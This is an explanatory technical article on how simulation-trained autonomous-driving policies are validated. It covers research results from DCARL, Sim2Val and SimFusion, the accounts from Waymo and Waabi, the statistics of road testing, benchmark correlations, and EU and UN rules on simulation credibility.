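Rare accidents are the hardest problem. Suppose the learned policy saves a little time on every trip but causes a serious crash once in 1,000 attempts. A set of 100 trials has a 90% chance of containing no crash. The average reward and σ would then both look good, and Q_low would be too high. The baseline's record may also miss rare crashes, but engineers can at least inspect a rule-based planner's rules.

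### DCARL on a vehicle

The team tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The results compare DCARL's performance with the default planner's as the amount of data grows. In *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, Zhong Cao told Ukrainian News that performance in simulations and road tests kept improving as driving distance and data increased. Team leader Diange Yang said that large-scale tests on open roads were still to come.

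These statements and the paper's abstract give the direction of the change but not its size, the distance driven or the number of interventions. The team has released its code and the data needed to reproduce three experiments, so other researchers can check the calculations. The road tests are stronger evidence for learning from driving data with a baseline to fall back on than for training in a crude simulator, because DCARL was designed to learn from the data it collects while driving.

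### Regressions elsewhere

A policy that improves on past failures can get worse at something else. In *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, Lai (2024) says that driving policies that learn in stages commonly forget what they learned earlier. A clear example comes from the bus study, in which Yang and colleagues tested four policies in simulation on more than 2,500 scenes from past interventions. In the results, higher numbers are always better.

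| Policy | Overall score | Stayed on drivable road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.56 | 98.64 | 42.87 | 61.28 | 41.08 |
| Retrained on the failures | 51.53 | 99.16 | 60.04 | 60.88 | 44.50 |
| Safe variations added | 51.23 | 92.22 | 60.72 | 61.00 | 37.74 |
| Full method | 69.66 | 99.02 | 85.67 | 58.70 | 75.42 |

Adding safe variations barely changed the overall score, but the bus left the drivable road much more often. The full method avoided this and raised the overall score by 56%, or by 35% compared with simple retraining. Yang and colleagues' abstract gives a gain of 48.6%, which matches neither figure.

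All these scenes come from past interventions, so the scores can't show whether the new policy got worse at ordinary driving. The loop includes a check on ordinary scenes, but Yang and colleagues don't report its results or an intervention rate for buses that returned to the road with the new policy. Their examples, such as a bus that now plans to stop at a red light, come from replaying the original failure.

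Developers who repeatedly check a policy on the same scenes can gradually fit it to them, as with val14. Failures recorded after training ended are a better test. Developers also need ordinary scenes that they seldom test on, and should look at each measure as well as the total.

### Five robots among twelve vehicles

In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) completed part of the loop with physical robots. They trained a controller in CARLA, then ran it on seven virtual vehicles and five small wheeled robots that shared a simulated town. CARLA copied the robots' movements. The robots added real motors, wheels and delays, but the surroundings they sensed were simulated. A central computer set the merging order, so the tests did not include negotiation with human drivers.

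The controller uses control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a safety margin can shrink. In the simplest form, the rule is

db/dt ≥ −αb

where b is the margin, such as the gap beyond a safe following distance. If α is 0.5 per second, a 10-metre margin may shrink by at most 5 m/s and a 2-metre margin by 1 m/s. A neural network adjusts settings such as α, along with the controller's preferred acceleration and steering. Training minimises a loss that combines driving costs, such as energy and travel time, with penalties for negative margins.

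When the team moved the controller to the robots, the loss was higher than in simulation. They updated the controller twice, each time with data from one run. After about 1,500 training iterations, the loss fell almost to its level in simulation. This result held across five random starting points for the training.

The fall in loss shows that the settings fit the robots' data better, but not that the vehicles had fewer collisions, because Ahmad and colleagues do not compare success rates before and after fine-tuning. The same total loss can also come from different combinations of travel time, energy use and safety. TerraTransfer reports a similar problem with camera policies, where the student with the lower action loss drove much worse.

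Ahmad and colleagues compared the trained controller with two hand-tuned versions and IDM. With 12 vehicles, every vehicle under the trained controller reached its destination without a collision, compared with 50% to 59% under the others. The hand-tuned versions also used control barrier functions, so the functions alone did not ensure success on this hardware.

The study also reports lower fuel use and travel time, but it divides both by the success rate. For IDM, this raises the fuel figure from about 283 units per successful vehicle to 533. The trained controller used 393, so its successful vehicles burned more fuel than IDM's. The extra fuel may be reasonable for getting every vehicle through.

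### Waymo's account of its loop

Operating companies have far more road data than these research groups, but they publish less about individual changes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a loop that connects the company's driverless cars with simulation. Software called the Waymo Critic looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and engineers concentrate on the most difficult cases. The Waymo Critic has a different purpose from the critic network in PPO.

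Waymo considers log replay inadequate and uses simulated traffic that reacts to the policy's driving, which also allows training by reinforcement learning. It links this work to its Waymo World Model, a neural simulator that generates camera and lidar data. The World Model is much more detailed than the object-level simulators behind Gigaflow and TerraZero, so Waymo's experience is not direct evidence that training in low-fidelity simulators works.

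Waymo says that its safety data validates all ten lessons. But its record over 322 million km without a human driver reflects the whole system, so it can't show how much the retraining loop contributed. To show that, Waymo would have to publish more specific data, such as how often a type of mistake occurred on the road before and after a round of retraining.

### Waabi's unpractised route

In September 2026, a truck from the Canadian company Waabi drove about 300 miles (480 km) from Dallas to San Antonio in about four and a half hours. According to Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026), the company had not simulated the route, driven it for practice or collected new data on it. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder and chief executive, said the safety driver never took over.

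Waabi presents the result on its own site under the title "Built to generalize. Proven on I-35." The run did not test the retraining loop. The policy had no training specific to this route, but its extensive earlier training may have included similar highways. One run without an intervention shows that such a trip is possible, but not how often the truck would need help on other unfamiliar roads.

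Waabi describes its simulator, Waabi World, as a neural digital replica of the real world. The company can also add simulated road users to what a real truck perceives on the road. In an earlier account, Waabi said it mainly reserved road tests for final validation. Simulation is therefore central to its development, but the simulator is again a detailed one.

To check the simulator, Waabi recreates a moment from a real drive, lets the virtual truck continue from there and measures how far the two drives diverge. Transport Topics reports in *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* that the company does this for thousands of driving segments, each about 20 seconds long, and claims 99.7% accuracy. How good that result is depends on what the percentage measures. If the remaining 0.3% were a share of the distance travelled, the error after 20 seconds at 60 mph would be 1.6 metres,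 which is small along an empty highway but serious sideways. A close match with a recorded drive also doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the truck had done something else.

| Claim | Published support |
|---|---|
| Waymo's simulation finds rare events before its cars meet them | A description of the method, without a before-and-after comparison on the road |
| Waymo's Critic provides continuous feedback | The approximate distance it reviews |
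| Waabi World is 99.7% accurate | Thousands of short comparisons with real drives |
| Waabi's truck can drive a new highway without practice | One trip, as described by the chief executive |
| Waabi's policy works in a new Volvo truck without retraining | A statement by Waabi that the truck drove on highways and surface streets |

### Crediting simulation for a fleet's improvement

A fleet changes in many ways from year to year. Waymo's lessons include combining cameras with lidar and radar, using detailed maps, moving to fewer and larger models, and adding a separate safety layer that checks every planned path. If its cars have fewer collisions after a year in which several of these improved, no one can tell from the total which change was responsible. The fleet also collects more real driving data during the year, which would help even if the simulator stayed the same.

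The mix of roads can change too. Suppose a policy needs 2 interventions per 1,000 km in cities and 0.5 on highways. If the share of highway driving rises from 20% to 50%, the average falls from 1.7 to 1.25, which looks like a 26% improvement even though the policy has not changed.

A company could measure how much simulation contributes by training two versions of a policy on the same road data and adding the simulated failures to only one. It would then assign the versions at random to similar vehicles driving the same streets during the same weeks. If both groups had the same sensors, maps and safety layer, a difference in interventions or collisions would be good evidence of the simulated training's effect. Neither Waymo's account nor Waabi's includes such a comparison.

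## How much real driving it takes to confirm a simulated gain

Comparing two versions of a policy on the road takes enough driving to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The distance required depends on how rare the measured events are and how large the improvement is. Simulation can reduce that distance if its results correlate with road results, but that correlation has to be measured first.

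### The rule of three

Suppose collisions happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the event rate after n km without an event is about 3/n. Showing that a policy has fewer than one collision per million km therefore takes 3 million km without a collision. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would need 100 days. If one collision occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million km.

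Short demonstrations put only a very loose upper bound on the intervention rate. Waabi's truck covered 480 km without an intervention, but its true rate could still be as high as one every 160 km. The off-road vehicles in *MILER* covered 17.3 km, so their bound is one every 5.8 km. Gigaflow's policy averaged 3 million km between incidents in simulation, and confirming that rate on a road would take 9 million km without an incident.

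The bound applies only to the policy that drove the distance, and only on roads and in weather like those in the test. A developer who retrains the policy after 2 million clean km can't simply count that distance toward the new version, because retraining may have introduced new mistakes.

### Detecting a halved intervention rate

To find out whether a new policy is better than the old one, a developer can have both drive the same distance and count interventions. If the policies are equally good, each intervention is equally likely to come from either. If the new policy has half the old rate, the old policy accounts for two-thirds of the total. The number of interventions needed to tell two-thirds from one-half is

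N = [1.96√(½ × ½) + 0.84√(⅔ × ⅓)]² / (⅔ − ½)² ≈ 68

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equally good policies to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the intervention rate (80% power). About 45 of the 68 interventions would come from the old policy and 23 from the new one. If the old policy has one intervention per 1,000 km, each policy has to drive about 45,000 km.

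Smaller improvements require much more driving:

| True reduction in the rate | Interventions needed in total | Distance per policy, if the old rate is one per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19 | 15,000 km |
| 50% | 68 | 45,000 km |
| 20% | 633 | 352,000 km |
| 10% | 2,831 | 1.5 million km |

The distance needed also grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. US drivers have one police-recorded crash per 829,000 km. If the old policy crashed at that rate, each policy would have to drive about 38 million km to show that the new one crashed half as often.

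These figures assume that the events are independent. If one set of roadworks causes ten interventions in a morning, those ten provide less information than ten in different places, and the test needs more driving. Safety drivers can also bias the result if they know which policy is running and trust one more than the other.

### Pairing real drives with simulated ones

A developer can learn more from each kilometre by measuring something that every drive produces, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. The average measurement will still depend partly on how hard the test drives happened to be, but simulation can help correct for this.

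The developer recreates each of the n real drives in a simulator, which gives n pairs of results. The same policy then drives k further recorded scenes in simulation only. If its simulated gaps were larger in the paired scenes than in the further ones, the real drives were probably easier than average, and the developer lowers the real estimate:

corrected average = F̄ − β(Ḡ_paired − Ḡ_further)

Here F̄ is the average real result, the two Ḡ terms are average simulated results, and β scales the correction. Suppose the real gaps average 11 metres, while the simulated gaps average 12 metres in the paired scenes and 10 metres in the others. With β = 0.8, the corrected average is 11 − 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 9.4 metres.

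Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Its usefulness depends on r, its correlation with the real result, so it doesn't have to be accurate. A simulator that overstates every gap by 3 metres gives the same correction, because the error cancels in the subtraction.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, derive the best β. For any β, the variance of the corrected average is

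[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k

The first part comes from the paired drives and the second from the further simulations. The minimum is at β = [k/(n + k)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), where the variance becomes

[Var(F)/n] × [1 − r²k/(n + k)]

Real driving alone gives a variance of Var(F)/n, so the second bracket is the fraction of that variance left after adding simulation. With r = 0.8 and k = 10n, it is 1 − 0.64 × 10/11, or about 0.42. About 420 paired drives and 4,200 further simulations would then be as informative as 1,000 real drives alone. The table gives this fraction for other cases.

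| Correlation | One further simulation per pair | Ten per pair | Unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With a weak correlation, even unlimited simulation saves little. At r = 0.5, it never replaces more than a quarter of the real drives.

### Savings in NVIDIA's tests

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives and a detailed simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had 138 pairs and 781 further simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 further simulations for curvy roads. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for both measures, the nearest distance to another vehicle and the deviation from the lane centre.

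At intersections, the method cut the variance of the average nearest distance by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives instead of 138. The estimate fell from 10.56 to 9.59 (presumably metres), and its standard error from 1.02 to 0.42. Variance fell by 81.7% for lane position at intersections and by 69.5% for nearest distance on curvy roads. With 781 further simulations, even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results could have cut the variance by only 85%, so a better simulator would have added almost no precision at intersections.

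The same mathematics can combine two simulators. In one type of nuPlan scene, Luo and colleagues used a faster test, in which other traffic does not react, to improve estimates from a slower test in which it does. This reduced the number of slower runs they needed from 715 to 350.

These savings apply to averages, which the developers acknowledge may not capture safety-critical failures. If none of the 138 real drives includes a collision, developers can't calculate how simulated collisions correlate with real ones. The method therefore doesn't reduce the 3 million km required by the rule of three. It also assumes that all the drives are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, but test teams often seek out difficult scenes.

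### Measuring the correlation again for a new policy

All the driving pairs in *Sim2Val* came from one policy, so the measured correlation may not hold for another. Two policies can fail for different reasons, and the simulator may reproduce only one of those reasons.

Training a policy in the same simulator used to test it removes the mistakes that the simulator can show, so its simulated results become uniformly good. Its remaining mistakes on the road come disproportionately from what the simulator leaves out, such as brakes that respond late or cyclists that go undetected. Simulated results then do little to predict which real drives will go badly, even if the same simulator predicted this well for an older policy trained on human driving.

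Luo and colleagues' test on a four-legged robot fits this concern. They trained its policy in simulation and compared how closely it followed speed commands in simulation and on the real robot. Across 200 pairs, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. We can't conclude from one robot that training in simulation caused the low correlation, because the simulator may have modelled that robot badly.

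Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. They appear to get this figure by comparing 200 real tests with 145 paired ones, without counting the 50 pairs used to train the network. The variance fell by only about 6%.

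Using an old correlation for a new policy can be worse than ignoring simulation. Suppose a developer measured r = 0.9 for the old policy and reuses the matching β with ten further simulations per pair. The developer would calculate a variance 0.26 times that of real driving alone. If the new policy's true correlation is 0.3 and the spread of results is unchanged, the variance is 1.25 times that of real driving alone, and the reported margin of error is less than half as wide as it should be. Collecting new pairs for the new policy prevents this, because the developer can then estimate the correct β and see when simulation no longer helps.

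### Predicting when simulators agree

Detailed simulation is also expensive, but a low-fidelity simulator can replace some of it if developers know when to trust the results. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a detailed simulator and recorded whether the test outcomes matched. They trained a classifier to predict a match from the scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.

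A search program then generates increasingly dangerous scenarios. The low-fidelity simulator runs a scenario if the classifier's predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise the detailed simulator runs it. The team checks every failure from the low-fidelity simulator in the detailed one before counting it.

The team tested two driving systems that also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini, from the University of Tartu, had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway. The simulators' results agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

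Most of this agreement was about safe scenarios. The low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators both showed a failure in only 1.7% of cases, and the low-fidelity ones reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures seen in the high-fidelity ones. The precision and recall figures imply that the low-fidelity simulators raised false alarms more often than they missed failures, although Sorokin and colleagues write the opposite.

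The table gives the average number of confirmed failures in six searches of equal length. The surrogate is a model that predicts a scenario's outcome without running it.

| Test | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed runs. On the pedestrian test, it needed 62 seconds per failure, including the time to collect training pairs, while the surrogate needed 99.

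The classifier accounts for only part of the increase in failures found. On the highway test, Sorokin and colleagues found 22% more failures with it than by choosing between the simulators at random. That implies about 36 failures with random choice, more than twice as many as with the detailed simulator alone.

SimFusion is better suited to finding failures than to certifying that a policy is safe. The team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, where 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the highway cases failed. The search is also designed to find dangerous scenarios, so its failure count can't be converted into a rate per kilometre.

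This study used detailed simulators as the reference and reported no results from real roads. The same approach could help choose which scenarios to stage on a track, but the classifier would then need hundreds of real runs for training.

### Whether benchmark scores predict road performance

Developers mostly compare policies by their scores on nuPlan, NAVSIM, HUGSIM and AlpaSim. For these scores to show which policy drives better on the road, they must correlate with real-world performance across policies. *Sim2Val* measured a correlation between simulated and real results across drives by a single policy.

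*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight camera-based planners' published scores on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the planners in the same order. An older measure, the distance from the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop driving in a set of seven planners.

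Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, while avoiding at-fault collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners avoided at-fault collisions in at least 97.8% of NAVSIM scenes, so their collision scores differed little. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM, but fell to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

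With eight planners, the true rank correlation behind the 0.90 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.98, and the one behind the 0.45 could be zero. The planners may also have had different training data for the two benchmarks. More importantly, both scores come from simulation, as they do in the other large comparisons:

| Benchmark or simulator | Compared with | Policies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
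| NAVSIM's newer version | nuPlan's closed-loop score | 83 | 0.89 |
| NAVSIM's original score | Bench2Drive in CARLA | 8 | 0.90 (rank) |
| Reconstructed scenes in *DREAM* | Real robot arms | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 |

*DREAM* (2026), in the last row, tested three policies on two tasks, including putting a block in a bowl, on a real robot arm and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. Success rates in simulation were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the real arm, but the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. However, three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a correct ranking on any one task would occur by luck one time in six.

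Robotics researchers also measure how serious a wrong ranking is. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real-world score between that policy and any other that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. If two policies succeed in 80% and 60% of real trials and simulation reverses them, each has a violation of 20 points. If simulation ranks a third policy correctly against both, its violation is zero and the average is 13.3 points. This metric would suit driving, where confusing two nearly equal policies matters less than choosing a dangerous one.

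*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors on recorded data predicted closed-loop driving in CARLA even more poorly than earlier work had suggested. Weighting errors more heavily at moments when the policy was uncertain raised the correlation by 13%. The researchers also tested this weighted measure in the real world, but on a small-scale platform instead of a car in traffic.

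None of these studies compares benchmark scores with interventions or collisions on public roads. Such a comparison would require a lot of driving. If ten policies each needed an intervention every 1,000 km on average, measuring each rate with a standard error of 20% would take 25 interventions per policy, or 250,000 km altogether.

#### Scores above the human driver

Policies can also be compared with recorded human drivers without new road tests, since the recorded driving worked on the real road. On nuPlan, however, both PDM-Closed and DriveRL outscore a replay of the human's route in IDM traffic. These policies may drive more smoothly or keep larger gaps than some people, but part of their lead arises because the simulated traffic no longer matches the recording. Once a policy outscores the human replay, further gains may reflect a better fit to the scoring rules rather than better driving.

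NAVSIM's newer score partly corrects for this by waiving a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule. Other benchmarks could build on this by publishing the human's score beside every policy's and investigating each scene where the human fails.

Even a perfect score on val14 would establish little about rare events. Its 1,118 scenes last at most 14 seconds each, which adds up to about 4.3 hours of driving, or 130 km at an average of 30 km/h. By the rule of three, a run without collisions would only rule out collision rates above one per 43 km. Many scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so each kilometre is more informative, but the result is harder to convert into a collision rate for ordinary driving.

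HUGSIM and AlpaSim use camera images, so they test perception too, but each has weaknesses as a predictor. *Argus* notes that HUGSIM's official score rates the plan a policy proposes at each step instead of the path the car takes. A policy could therefore score too well if its plans are sensible but the car follows them badly. AlpaSim's scenes last about 20 seconds on one track and 5.5 seconds on the other, too short for many problems to develop.

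A simulator ranking can be hard to interpret. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a small camera policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public data scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours. The small policy may be the better driver. But Alpamayo 1 may have learned from its larger dataset to handle situations that AlpaSim doesn't contain, or the small policy may have benefited from the seven hours of AlpaSim training scenes in its data. The small policy also did well on five other benchmarks without retuning, so a quirk of AlpaSim is a less likely explanation, but only a road test of both policies would settle which drives better.

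### What EU and UN rules require of simulation

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for a driverless car, provided the manufacturer shows that it is credible. The EU's requirements are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full. A manufacturer that uses simulation to validate an automated driving system must:

- justify that the difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the purpose of each test;
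- compare the two using suitable measures, such as positions over time, time to collision or the moment braking begins;
- identify which settings affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins to match;
- list the scenarios used to check the simulator, along with their limits;
- keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, and document all of this in a "simulation handbook".

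The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The rules set no minimum correlation, so the manufacturer proposes a threshold for its own purpose. This approach is sensible because a simulator can be good enough for testing lane keeping and useless for testing emergency braking in rain, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement.

These requirements cover simulators that supply safety evidence. A manufacturer may train a policy in a simulator as crude as Gigaflow without proving that the simulator is realistic, as long as the evidence for the finished car comes from credible tests. If the manufacturer also uses the training simulator's results as evidence, that simulator must meet the requirements too.

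In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly to allow unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, but left the simulation requirements unchanged. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of automated driving systems but is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to respond, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

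According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, Regulation 185 and a companion global regulation require evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads, and proof that each test environment is fit for its purpose. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the approach relies less on fixed pass marks than on monitoring after approval and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors judge the combined coverage of all three kinds of test. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement.

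ISO, the international standards organisation, has also published a new common method for manufacturers to check simulators. Highways News describes the document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, as the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers a simulator's performance, how its developers built it and how testers use it. A manufacturer can submit the results of the assessment as evidence under Regulation 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

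The EU rules also require manufacturers to report each year how their vehicles performed on the road and to show that this is consistent with the safety assessment made before approval. If 1,500 cars each drove 20,000 km a year, they would cover 30 million km, ten times the distance they would need to drive without a collision to support a claim of less than one collision per million km.
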